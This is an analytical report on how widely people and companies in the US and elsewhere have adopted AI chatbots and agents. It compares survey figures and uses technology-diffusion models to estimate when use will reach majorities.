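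The two May polls agree on 65%, which suggests that use rose in the spring, though it is less clear by how much. Edison Research's figure was 52% in February, which means a gain of 13 points in three months. The Elon University poll also rose from 52% to 65%, but its 52% dates from early 2025. If both are right, weekly use stayed flat for a year and then jumped, which is hard to believe given other data from 2025. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, shows personal use rising from 55% to 67% among men and from 43% to 58% among women between April and November 2025. More likely, the polls measure slightly different things and some of the 13-point gain came before February.

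### Is daily use 24% or 8%?

In February, 24% of adults told Pew that they use chatbots at least once a day. Two weeks later, only about 8% told Ipsos that they had used AI on six or seven days of the past week. Both polls have margins of error of around two points, so chance can't explain a threefold difference. Neither can the definition of AI, since Ipsos used the broader one and should have got the higher number.

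Pew asked people about their habits, with answers such as "about once a day" and "several times a week", while Ipsos asked them to count days. An office worker who uses ChatGPT from Monday to Friday would probably tell Pew "about once a day", but Ipsos would put her in its band of two to five days. This can't explain the whole difference between the surveys, because that band held about a quarter of all adults, and nearly two-thirds of them would have to call themselves daily users for the results to match.

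When asked how often they use chatbots, many people probably picture a day of heavy use. In Pew's survey, 16% of adults said they use chatbots several times a day or more. Ipsos asked users about the day of the week they used AI most, and their answers imply that about 19% of adults used it several times or more on that day.

The surveys' results are much closer when the threshold is lower than daily use. Pew found that 34% of adults use chatbots at least several times a week, and Ipsos found that about 33% had used AI on two or more days. So "a third of adults use AI regularly" is a safer description of early 2026 than either daily figure.

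The share of adults using AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*. A change this large is unlikely to be sampling noise. It also suggests that existing users were using AI more often, because the share of adults using it weekly can't have more than doubled from 50%.

This series will be hard to extend because the October poll, of 2,015 adults, asked about the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week" and made "5 or more days" its top answer (Epoch AI, *Polling on AI usage*, 2026). The office worker now belongs in the top group, so that group should be larger than the old one even if nobody has changed their habits. The July poll doesn't fill the gap because its results cover only 1,103 people with jobs (Ipsos, 2026).

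### Payment and use at work

Most people who used AI in March used it lightly. On their busiest day of the week, 62% of users did only one or two quick tasks, while 6% (about 3% of all adults) used AI repeatedly or relied on it heavily throughout the day.

Few people paid for AI. In the same poll, 4% of adults paid for a ChatGPT subscription themselves, and 3% had one through an employer or school. The figures for Microsoft Copilot were higher, at 5% and 10%, but they include people who get it as part of Microsoft 365 and may only have wanted other programs in it, such as Word. Excluding Copilot, between 4% and about 10% of adults paid for at least one AI service. The share is 4% if everyone who paid for another service also paid for ChatGPT, and about 10% if nobody paid for more than one.

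AI is more common at work than these subscriptions suggest. Half of the 23,717 employees Gallup surveyed in February used AI in their work, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Only 28% used it at least a few times a week, and 13% used it daily. Pew's figure for the same month was 38% of workers, but Pew asked only about chatbots.

People with paid plans are more likely to use AI for work. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports that, among employed people who had used AI in the past week, 38% of those on free plans used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own plan and 76% of those whose employer paid. Employer-paid subscriptions may lead workers to use AI more for work, or workers who already use AI heavily may ask their employers for subscriptions.

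Half of the people who used AI for work in March used only a personal subscription or no subscription, while a third used a service their employer provided. Some of the first group must work at firms whose managers would say the firm doesn't use AI.

Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that AI assists 5.7% of work hours, which matches the outcome Todd used to score forecasts of AI use at work. In Epoch AI's March data, 27% of people who used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks said it had replaced some of their existing tasks, and 21% said they had started doing new tasks because of it. This level of use is well short of giving an agent a quarter of one's computer work, the highest threshold on the ladder.

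### How many people have an agent

Surveys don't reliably show how many people have an agent. In March, 9% of past-week AI users told Ipsos they had used a system that completed tasks autonomously, or 4% to 5% of adults. Two months later, 20% of the language model users in the Elon University poll said they had built a custom AI agent, including 36% of those under 30. It's unlikely that twice as many people had built an agent as had ever used one. Many of those who said they had built one were probably thinking of a chatbot with saved instructions, which doesn't act on a user's behalf.

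Muse is easier to count because Meta can see the accounts. By October 21, six weeks after the launch, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse, or about 3% of adults in the two countries. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that about a quarter of these people now used it daily, according to a Ukrainian article, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). This implies roughly 2.5 million daily users, or less than 1% of adults.

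Weekly use seems to be only slightly higher. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal Meta data from some weeks after the launch, when more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. These figures differ because they count use differently. Use is harder to define for agents than for chatbots, since a person whose agent sorts their mail every morning may go weeks without typing a prompt.

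None of these numbers measures how many people have passed the third threshold, which requires the agent to have acted through a connected account in the past week. Zuckerberg said connecting an email account or calendar was a popular use of Muse, but some weekly users will not have connected any account. So at most about 4 million people on Muse had passed the third threshold at that point, a little over 1% of American and Canadian adults.

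Dots comes only with paid ChatGPT plans, so the number of subscribers limits how many people can have one. In March, 7% of American adults, or about 19 million people, had access to a paid ChatGPT subscription, and most of them have probably not connected a dot to anything. Some people also use smaller companies' agents, or coding agents that can reach their other accounts. A reasonable guess is that no more than one American adult in twenty had passed the third threshold with any of these agents by the end of October.

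That could change fast. Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, reports that Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do, which gives the company a strong reason to promote it. Сизов reports that Meta also plans to keep Muse free for most users and is building capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years. Yet reaching a majority of the world's adults would take about three billion users.

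### Who doesn't use chatbots, and why

Younger adults are much more likely to use chatbots than older adults. In the Pew Research Center's February survey, 66% of adults under 30 used them, compared with 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 and older. Daily use was 34% among people aged 30 to 49 and 7% among those 65 and older. Men and women were about equally likely to use chatbots, but 27% of men used them daily, compared with 20% of women.

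AI use is also more common among people with higher incomes and more education. Pew found that 41% of lower-income adults used chatbots, compared with 66% of upper-income adults. In the Census Bureau's 2025 data, 30% of people who hadn't finished high school reported AI use in their household, compared with 75% of people with a bachelor's degree.

These gaps appear to be narrowing. Less-educated groups made the biggest gains between April and August 2025, according to NORC. PPC Land reports that in Edison Research's May data, 51% of people aged 55 and over used AI weekly, and the gap between households above and below $100,000 a year was only eight points, at 71% and 63%. But a single cutoff at $100,000 puts much of the middle class in the lower group, which hides how little the poorest households use AI.

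Most non-users have chosen not to use chatbots. Pew asked them about five possible reasons, and the shares who called each one a major reason were:

- not being interested, 60%
- worry about how their personal information would be used, 54%
- not trusting chatbots to be accurate, 45%
- not knowing how to use them, 29%
- fear that others would judge them, 3%

The basic versions of the main chatbots are free, so price probably keeps few Americans from using one at all, though Pew didn't ask about cost.

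About two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year, and about a fifth thought it at least somewhat likely. If exactly that fifth started, around 60% of adults would be using chatbots by February 2027. The May polls suggest that Americans may have already passed that level, so non-users' expectations are probably not a very good forecast. The two-thirds who thought they were unlikely to start are only about a third of all adults, so even if they never do, a majority would still use chatbots.

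The worry about personal information is a bigger obstacle for agents than for chatbots, because a personal agent is of little use until it can read the user's mail or calendar, while a chatbot user can keep private matters out of the conversation. In Pew's survey, 71% of all adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and they must include many people who are happy to use a chatbot. Agents may therefore spread more slowly than chatbots did, even if they are just as cheap and easy to get.

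### Differences between countries

Surveys are hard to compare across countries because their questions and dates differ so much. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute instead uses anonymized usage data from Microsoft's own software to estimate the share of each country's working-age population that uses AI tools. It counts the AI users in that data, scales the count up to include phones and computers that run other companies' systems, and adjusts for how many people in the country have a device and an internet connection. It then divides the estimated number of users by the number of people of working age.

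The last step makes the measure "population-normalized". Without it, ranking countries by number of users would mostly rank them by population. Ten million AI users, for example, would be more than the whole population of Singapore but only about 1% of working-age people in India.

Microsoft estimated that about 16% of people worldwide used AI in the second half of 2025. The average was about 25% in richer countries and 14% in the rest. Usage was over 60% in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore and under 10% in many poorer countries.

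Microsoft's percentages are probably too low. Its estimate for the United States was about 28%, but in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025), a survey from around the start of December 2025, 3,382 of 5,660 respondents (60% before weighting) had used an AI service in the past week. People who answer online surveys may use AI more than average, and Epoch AI may define a service more broadly than Microsoft does, but a gap this wide suggests that Microsoft misses many users. The most likely source of error is the scaling step, because Microsoft has to infer phone use from computer use. This error could be larger in countries where most people have only a phone. The order of the countries is probably more reliable than the percentages.

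If Microsoft misses half of all users everywhere, the true figure for the world would have been about a third of working-age people, still a minority. Microsoft's world estimate rose by 1.2 points between the first and second halves of 2025. At that pace, it would take about 14 years to reach half of working-age people, but less than 4 if the real level and growth were both twice as high. These forecasts crudely assume steady growth, and the American polls suggest that growth sped up in 2026. But both forecasts are for any use of AI tools, a much lower bar than having a powerful agent.

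Future growth will have to come mostly from outside rich countries. Epoch AI notes that 30% of internet users in high-income countries already used ChatGPT weekly by mid-2025, which leaves less room for growth there, and that a growing share of new users live outside the United States.

Most American adults can get a chatbot and have used one in the past week, which puts them past the first two thresholds on the ladder. Weekly users became a clear majority only recently, perhaps as late as the spring of 2026. Very few American adults have reached the third threshold by letting an agent act through one of their accounts. Most of the world's adults have probably passed only the first. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that about three-quarters of the world's people were online in 2025, and most of them can reach a free chatbot. None of these surveys measures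 the fourth threshold, at which an agent does day-long professional work for its user, but the people who have reached it can't outnumber the few percent who have a working agent.

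## How far companies have adopted AI

The Census Bureau's business survey found that 24.6% of American firms used AI in the two weeks to October 4, 2026. In McKinsey's survey that spring, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization used it regularly. Most companies already use AI by McKinsey's figure, but the Census Bureau's share would have to roughly double to reach a majority.

### What each source counts

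The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 firms every two weeks, and roughly 20,000 answer. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) shows that the firms that answer closely match the mix of American firms by size, which makes the survey the best source for the share of firms that use AI. The national share was 17.3% in early November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

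The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,503 British businesses by telephone. It found that 32% used at least one AI technology, up from 16% a year earlier, according to Ingham (2026) in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. The government published the result on October 29, but the interviews took place between January and April. In June, the ONS, Britain's statistics office, found that 35% of firms with at least ten employees used AI.

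Ramp sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, so it can see what its customers buy. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for an AI product or service in September. This figure leaves out businesses that use only free chatbots and includes any that pay for subscriptions nobody uses.

Yotzov and colleagues worked with central banks to survey chief executives and finance chiefs, and found that 69% of firms use AI. They counted a firm as using AI if it used any form of it, from text generation to data processing with machine learning. The McKinsey figure comes from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), which weights answers by each country's share of world GDP.

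| Source | When | Population | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, in Kent Applied | September 21 to October 4, 2026 | US firms with employees | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| UK government, in Ingham | January to April 2026 | 3,503 UK businesses | Uses at least one AI technology | 32% |
| ONS | June 2026 | UK firms with 10 or more employees | Uses at least one AI technology | 35% |
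| Ramp, in Benaich | September 2026 | US businesses in Ramp's payment data | Paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Firm uses some form of AI | 69% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | May to June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Organization regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

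Ramp's figure is more than twice the Census Bureau's, even though Ramp can't see the use of free tools. The most likely reason is that Ramp's customers are unusual. Among those with venture capital funding, 80% paid for AI in March, according to Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents the September figure as more than half of "all businesses", but it covers only the businesses in Ramp's sample.

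McKinsey's respondents are even less representative of the typical firm. Thirty-six percent work at organizations with revenue above $1 billion, while only 0.9% of American firms have 250 or more employees. McKinsey's adoption figure is therefore useful for understanding what large companies are doing, but not for determining whether most companies have AI.

### The changing Census question

The Census Bureau's trend should be read carefully because the bureau has reworded its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services". A bakery that used ChatGPT to write job advertisements could answer no, since advertisements aren't what it sells. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of businesses answering yes to that wording rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025.

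The bureau then began asking about "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18%. Allen found that the share rose most in manufacturing, by 159%, and least in professional services, by 47%. This makes sense if the old question missed manufacturers that used AI in their offices. If the two series are joined, about eight points of the apparent growth come from the change in wording.

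The second change came on October 19, 2026, when the bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" to comply with an executive order. Willison (2026) quotes all three wordings in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The examples also changed, and now include customer service agents and generative tools for marketing. They may remind some firms of uses they would have forgotten, while the new name may discourage others from reporting theirs. The 24.6% figure dates from just before the change, so it is the last one we can compare directly with November 2025.

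### Counting firms and counting employees

In a hypothetical economy of 100 firms, 95 small firms have 6 employees each, four medium-sized firms have 95 each, and one large firm has 1,200. The 2,150 workers are split between small and large firms in about the same proportions as in the United States, where, according to Allen's figures, 27% of employment is in firms with fewer than 50 employees and 56% is in firms with 250 or more.

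Now suppose that 21 of the small firms, two of the medium-sized firms and the large firm use AI.

| Question | Count | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of firms use AI? | 24 of 100 | 24% |
| What share of workers have an employer that uses AI? | 1,516 of 2,150 | 71% |
| What share of workers use AI, if a quarter of the staff at those firms do? | 379 of 2,150 | 18% |

So most companies don't use AI and neither do most workers, but most workers have an employer that does. The share of workers whose employer uses AI depends almost entirely on the large firm. If that firm gave up AI, this share would fall from 71% to 15%, while the share of firms using AI would fall by one point.

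Weighting may not explain the whole gap between the Census Bureau's and the executives' figures, even though the example's 24% and 71% are close to them. Allen compares the Census Bureau's finding that 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025 with an estimate, from the American part of the executive survey, that 78% of the labor force worked at firms using AI. He thinks sampling and units of analysis are probably the biggest reason for the difference.

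Census Bureau data suggest that weighting matters less than that. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI last winter and that those firms employed 32% of workers. Weighting by employment narrows the 60-point gap by only 14 points because many large firms, unlike the one in the example, told the bureau they didn't use AI. Even in October 2026, only 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used it, according to Willison's chart, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four.

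The rest of the gap must come from differences in what the surveys ask and who answers them. Executives who see AI as a sign of good management may be quick to say their company uses it. Allen suggests that firms answering the Census Bureau may think it is asking only about substantial use. About one in ten of those firms say they don't know.

The Census figure of 32% is probably somewhat too low. About 41% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs in November 2025, so firms where someone uses AI must employ at least 41% of workers. In the Census working paper, firms where workers use AI for their tasks also employ 41% of workers, and some of those firms have never formally adopted it. But only 23% of American firms meet even this looser test, so "most companies", defined as more than half of firms with employees, have not yet adopted AI.

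### When half of American firms will use AI

The Census share rose by 7.3 percentage points in just under 11 months. It will reach half in late 2029 if it keeps gaining the same number of points each year, or in mid-2028 if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate. An S-curve fitted to the two figures reaches half at the end of 2028.

Firms' plans give some support for steady growth. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's report on a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. Firms were too optimistic in 2023, when they expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%.

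In Ramp's data, 56% of firms paid for AI in July and 55.9% in September, although Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* describes the share of businesses using AI as "rapidly approaching 100%". Two months is too short a period to establish a ceiling, and some firms may have switched to free tools. Still, if growth can stall at 56% among Ramp's customers, who are unusually keen on AI, it could also stall among ordinary firms.

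The share of British businesses that consider AI irrelevant to them fell from 51% to 38% in a year, according to Ingham. If that 38% never changed their minds, British adoption could still grow, but not above 62%.

### How much companies use it

All of these dates are for any use of AI, which meets at most the second threshold on the ladder. The Census Bureau would count a firm as using AI if it had asked a chatbot to shorten one email last week.

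The executives' average of 1.5 hours a week is less than 4% of a 40-hour week. It probably understates use in their firms, because executives are light users. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organizations. It found that executives sent fewer messages than other active users at the same firm, while trainees and early-career workers sent eight or nine more a week than average.

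Nine in ten executives surveyed said they had seen no effect from AI on jobs or productivity in three years. Most of that period came before today's agents, so their answers are weak evidence about what agents will do. They are better evidence that buying AI doesn't by itself change a business.

Other measures also suggest shallow use. Among American firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. The ONS found that only 10% of British adopters with ten or more employees use AI extensively. Half of the adopters in the UK government's survey reported higher productivity, but called the gain modest. In the same survey, only 14% of businesses considered AI tools highly or critically important.

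Companies' spending on AI is extremely uneven. TechInformed reports that the median firm paying for AI in Ramp's data spends $12 per employee a month, while the median firm in the top 1% spends $7,401. If a subscription costs $20 a month, $12 per employee would cover subscriptions for 60% of workers and leave nothing for agents that run all day.

However, use is growing fast inside firms that already have AI. Chatterji and colleagues found that the amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It rose fourfold among firms that had adopted the product by June 2025, so those firms account for about half of the growth and newer customers for the other half. Very little of the growth came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI employees and contractors wrote the paper, and the data cover only OpenAI's customers, but they come from usage records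 rather than people's memories.

In McKinsey's survey, 40% of respondents at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%.

These percentages can't be applied directly to all firms, but they allow a rough guess. If nearly 90% of the smaller organizations use AI and 22% are scaling agents, about a quarter of the users are scaling agents. Applying that ratio to the 24.6% of American firms that use AI, according to the Census Bureau, gives about 6% of all American firms. The true share could be lower, because McKinsey's "smaller" organizations include companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. It could also be higher, because a firm can have one working agent without scaling any. Either way, very few firms have reached the third threshold,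 at which an agent acts in the company's own systems.

### Why firms are slow

A firm saves money by giving a task to AI only if the computing and the checking together cost less than a person doing the task. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, write the condition for a task that takes a person one hour as

p · k/γ + w · v ≤ w

where w is the hourly wage, p is the price of a unit of computing, k/γ is the number of units needed for an acceptable result, including retries, and v is the time in hours that a person spends reviewing and correcting it.

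Suppose AI does an hour of work for an employee who costs $40 an hour. If the computing costs $2 and the employee spends 45 minutes checking the result, the total cost is $32, and the company saves $8. Free computing would raise the saving to only $10, while halving the checking time would raise it to $23. For work like this, a more reliable model that needs less checking is worth far more to the company than a cheaper one.

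The firm also has to pay to connect the AI to its systems. If this costs $20,000 and each task saves $8, the firm breaks even after 2,500 tasks. That takes less than a year for a company that does the task 50 times a week, but about ten years for one that does it once every working day. This difference may be a large part of why big companies are ahead with agents.

**Checking output.** The survey results are what we would expect if checking AI output used up much of the productivity gain, though the surveys don't measure checking time directly. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organization's operating profit to it. In the UK survey, 24% of adopters reported lower costs and 64% saw no immediate financial effect. Light use of AI could produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence at best.

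**Redesigning processes.** An agent that drafts insurance claims in a minute saves little time if each draft then waits a week for a manager's signature. About 6% of McKinsey's survey respondents reported large benefits from AI, and their organizations were more likely than others to have redesigned workflows around it. Good management may cause both the benefits and the redesign. Chatterji and colleagues found that public companies with more accumulated administrative and sales spending per employee by 2021, a common proxy for organizational capability, were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise later. Excluding technology and research-heavy sectors made the link weaker and no longer statistically significant. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that in British data, AI adoption is more strongly associated with organizational capital than the adoption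 of other technologies is.

**Data access.** A model can't use information that a company hasn't recorded, such as a price list that only a sales manager knows. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) studied businesses that connect their own software to Anthropic's Claude models. It concluded that complex uses need the right background information, and that some firms may have to modernize their data at considerable cost to supply it. The data are from August 2025 and cover early adopters, who probably have better records than most firms.

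Limited skills, expertise or understanding of what AI could do was the most common barrier in the UK government's survey, holding back 67% of adopters and 78% of firms planning to adopt. The ONS got much lower numbers when it asked what had prevented or delayed adoption in the previous three months. Firms with 100 to 249 employees cited lack of expertise most often, at about 18%, and 41% of firms with ten or more employees reported no barrier. A firm can feel short of skills without delaying adoption as a result.

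**Liability and security.** The evidence is thin and mixed. Few firms told the ONS that regulation had held them back. But Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026) reports that in the first UK government survey, firms that did face ethical concerns or unclear regulation rated them among the most significant barriers. Regulation may have held back few firms because British firms mostly use AI for text and administration, where mistakes do little harm. The risk is greater when an agent can send messages. Muse, for example, gave out its user's location. Liability and security could therefore become more common barriers as firms move from chatbots to agents.

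**Cost.** About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI. In the ONS data, 7% to 14% of firms cited cost, depending on size. Appel and colleagues found that businesses were not very sensitive to price and often used Claude most for more expensive tasks. Cost seems to matter less than skills for now, but agents use much more computing than chatbots, so they will cost more.

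The main obstacle for firms that don't use AI may be doubt that it would benefit them. In the UK government's survey, 65% of these firms saw no convincing commercial reason to adopt it, or no proof that it would pay off. Some of them, such as a plasterer with two employees, may well be right. Only 13% of British construction firms with ten or more employees use AI, compared with 58% in information and communication.

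### Can AI install itself?

Scott Alexander expected AI to spread faster than computers mainly because it could do the work of the IT department. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with a similar idea, that AI might work out for itself how to apply it in each workplace, as skilled workers did for earlier technologies.

In 2026, 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organization had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. Writing software that fits a company's systems is a large part of integration, so this is some evidence that agents are already doing work that used to slow companies down. But someone at the company still had to notice the need, direct the agent and decide that the result was good enough.

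Chatterji and colleagues found in ChatGPT Enterprise records that use accelerated in early 2026 among all groups of firms at once, regardless of the year they bought the product. If the main limit on use were the time each firm needs to learn, these groups would have sped up at different times. Something that reached all customers together, such as a better model or new features, probably raised use without each firm having to solve its own problems first. This supports the view that better AI can speed up adoption, but not that it can set itself up in a firm.

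New firms can also avoid much of the integration, because they have no old systems to connect. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* reports that 10% of small businesses founded in 2025 had paid for an AI service within six months, while an older group took more than six years to reach that level. Much of this difference must come from better products, since there was little to buy six years ago. New firms are also slow to replace old ones. Esposito and Zhang calculate that by 1998, American firms founded in 1978 or later accounted for only 42% of payroll employment.

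Smaller organizations are falling further behind large ones in scaling AI agents, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that AI can install itself. In McKinsey's survey, the share of large organizations scaling agents rose by 13 points, while the share of smaller ones didn't change. If AI could replace an IT department, it should most help organizations without one, and smaller organizations should be catching up. A lack of skills should also be less of a barrier over time, but most British adopters still reported a shortage.

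Both surveys ended before Muse and Dots came out in September, and those agents need far less setup than the systems large companies build. A five-person firm could connect a dot to its mailbox in an afternoon, but its owner would still have to think this is worth doing and accept the blame if the agent sends a customer the wrong price. If AI is starting to install itself, the first clear sign should come in 2027, with McKinsey's figure for smaller organizations rising from 22%, and rising faster than its figure for large ones.

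## What the spread of earlier technologies predicts

Most new technologies spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If AI follows this pattern, its growth so far in the United States suggests that most American workers will use it by around the start of 2027, and most American firms by around the start of 2029. These estimates cover only the simplest uses of AI. The dates for agents, and for the rest of the world, are later and much less certain.

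### Why adoption follows an S-curve

The standard formula comes from the study of farming. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, examined how American farmers switched to hybrid seed, which gave better harvests than the varieties they had been planting. He fitted a logistic curve to the figures for each state and district:

Y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here Y is the share of farmers' corn that is hybrid at time t, or more generally the share of people using a technology. K is the ceiling that Y eventually approaches. The growth rate r sets how steep the curve is, and t₀ is the midpoint, when Y reaches half of K. With r = 0.5 a year, a very small share grows by about 65% a year, and growth slows as fewer people are left to adopt the technology.

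Griliches found that profit explained much of the difference between places in when and how fast hybrid corn spread. Seed companies entered the most profitable markets first, and farmers switched faster where switching raised their profits more. Griliches (1960) later showed similar adoption curves for farm machines such as corn pickers, and noted the same shape in doctors' use of new drugs.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) reviews the two main explanations for the S-shape. The first is that people learn about a technology from its users, so adoption is slow while there are few of them. The second is that people differ in how much they would gain. As a product gets better or cheaper, it becomes worth having for more people, and if most people are near the average, adoption follows an S-curve even if nobody copies anyone else. Better models should speed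 up adoption more under the second explanation than under the first. The acceleration among ChatGPT Enterprise customers in early 2026 fits the second explanation better, because it reached old and new customers at the same time.

A logistic curve can't start from zero, because its growth depends on existing users. Frank Bass dealt with this in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which tested a new model on eleven products:

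dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, so 1 − F is the share still to come. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which people buy without any influence from earlier buyers, for example because of advertising. The coefficient of imitation, q, sets how much that rate rises as other people buy. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve. The two models can be almost identical once a product is established. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted both to home solar installations and found that they fit equally well, with p close to zero.

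*Product Adoption and Diffusion*, part of an online textbook, gives average values for developed countries of 0.001 for p and 0.51 for q. A product with these values reaches half of its eventual buyers in about 12 years. With the textbook's highest average for p (0.03) and lowest for q (0.38), it takes between six and seven years. Taking ten years to reach half of eventual buyers is therefore fairly ordinary for a consumer product.

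Personal agents have started faster than that. With p at 0.001, little more than 0.1% of eventual buyers would buy in the first year, but within weeks Muse had weekly users equal to about 1% of American and Canadian adults. However, trying a free agent is a much smaller commitment than buying a refrigerator.

### Arrival is faster than heavy use

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, across 15 technologies and 166 countries. Adoption here means the technology's arrival in a country, not its use by most people there. Use grows fastest soon after arrival, so Comin and Hobijn estimate the arrival date from how quickly growth slows.

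Newer technologies reach countries much sooner after they are invented. In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) found that a technology invented ten years later took 4.3 fewer years on average to reach a country, a trend that began long before computers. Differences between technologies also explained three times as much of the variation in these delays as differences between countries did, so knowing whether a technology is the internet or the railway helps predict the delay more than knowing whether the country is Japan or Nigeria.

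But poor countries still don't use new technologies as heavily as rich ones, even though the technologies now reach them sooner. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separates a technology's arrival date from its intensity of use, meaning how much a country uses it after it arrives, allowing for the country's income. Over two centuries, the gap in arrival dates between rich and poor countries narrowed, while the gap in intensity widened.

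Fink and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer technologies. The table converts their intensity estimates to percentages.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag | Intensity in developing economies, relative to advanced ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46% |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 years | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

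Fink and colleagues treat the mobile figures as evidence that poor countries can now catch up in intensity too. However, their 4G data measure access, since they count everyone within reach of a signal, including people who don't own a phone. The internet data count users, and they show a gap about as large as the one for electricity.

AI looks more like the internet in this respect. Most people online can reach a free chatbot, so the arrival lag was very short, but use differs widely between countries. According to Appel and colleagues, Singapore's use of Claude in August 2025 was 4.6 times the level expected from its working-age population, while Nigeria's was a fifth of the expected level.

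*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) studied about 115 technologies and found that S-shaped (logistic) curves no longer describe their spread once the measure includes how intensively people use each one. So a logistic curve may be a good model of how many people use an AI agent each week, but there is little reason to expect the share of work they give it to follow one.

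### AI beside electricity, the computer and the internet

Esposito and Zhang compare four technologies by counting years from each one's first usable product. They date electricity from the Niagara Falls to Buffalo power line in 1896, the personal computer from the first mass-market machines in 1977, the internet from its commercial opening in 1995, and AI from GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019.

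In the spring of 2026, seven years after GPT-2, 45% of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs. The internet reached 42% of workers after six years, while computers took 16 years to reach 46%, in 1993. The pattern is similar at home. Between 39% and 45% of adults used generative AI five to six years after GPT-2. Home internet access reached that level after five years, computer ownership after 22 and household electricity after 26.

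By this measure, AI has spread much faster than the computer but no faster than the internet. Its use may not grow steadily, since internet use at work was the same in 2003 as in 2001.

GPT-2 is an odd starting point because it could only continue a piece of text, often badly, and hardly anyone could have used it for their job. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave most workers their first chance to use a language model. If we count from then, AI took only three and a half years to reach 45%. But then we should also count from a later date for computers, at the equivalent stage, which Esposito and Zhang take to be the IBM PC of 1981. They also date an earlier breakthrough for each technology: the microprocessor for computers and the image-recognition system AlexNet for AI.

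The table shows how the start date affects the claim that AI spreads twice as fast as the computer. Its last column divides the 20 years used in the ten-year argument by AI's measured speed relative to the computer.

| Where the clocks start | Years for computers to reach 46% of workers | Years for AI to reach 45% | AI's relative speed | What 20 years becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor (1971) and AlexNet (2012) | 22 | 13.5 | 1.6 times | 12 years |
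| First mass-market PCs (1977) and GPT-2 (2019) | 16 | 7 | 2.2 times | 9 years |
| IBM PC (1981) and ChatGPT (2022) | 12 | 3.5 | 3.4 times | 6 years |

"Twice as fast" is therefore a reasonable guess, and perhaps a slightly cautious one, because the last row seems the fairest comparison of products that ordinary workers could use. Mixing the rows would exaggerate AI's lead. For example, AI looks almost five times as fast if it is counted from ChatGPT and computers are counted from 1977.

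### Why electric motors took decades to pay off

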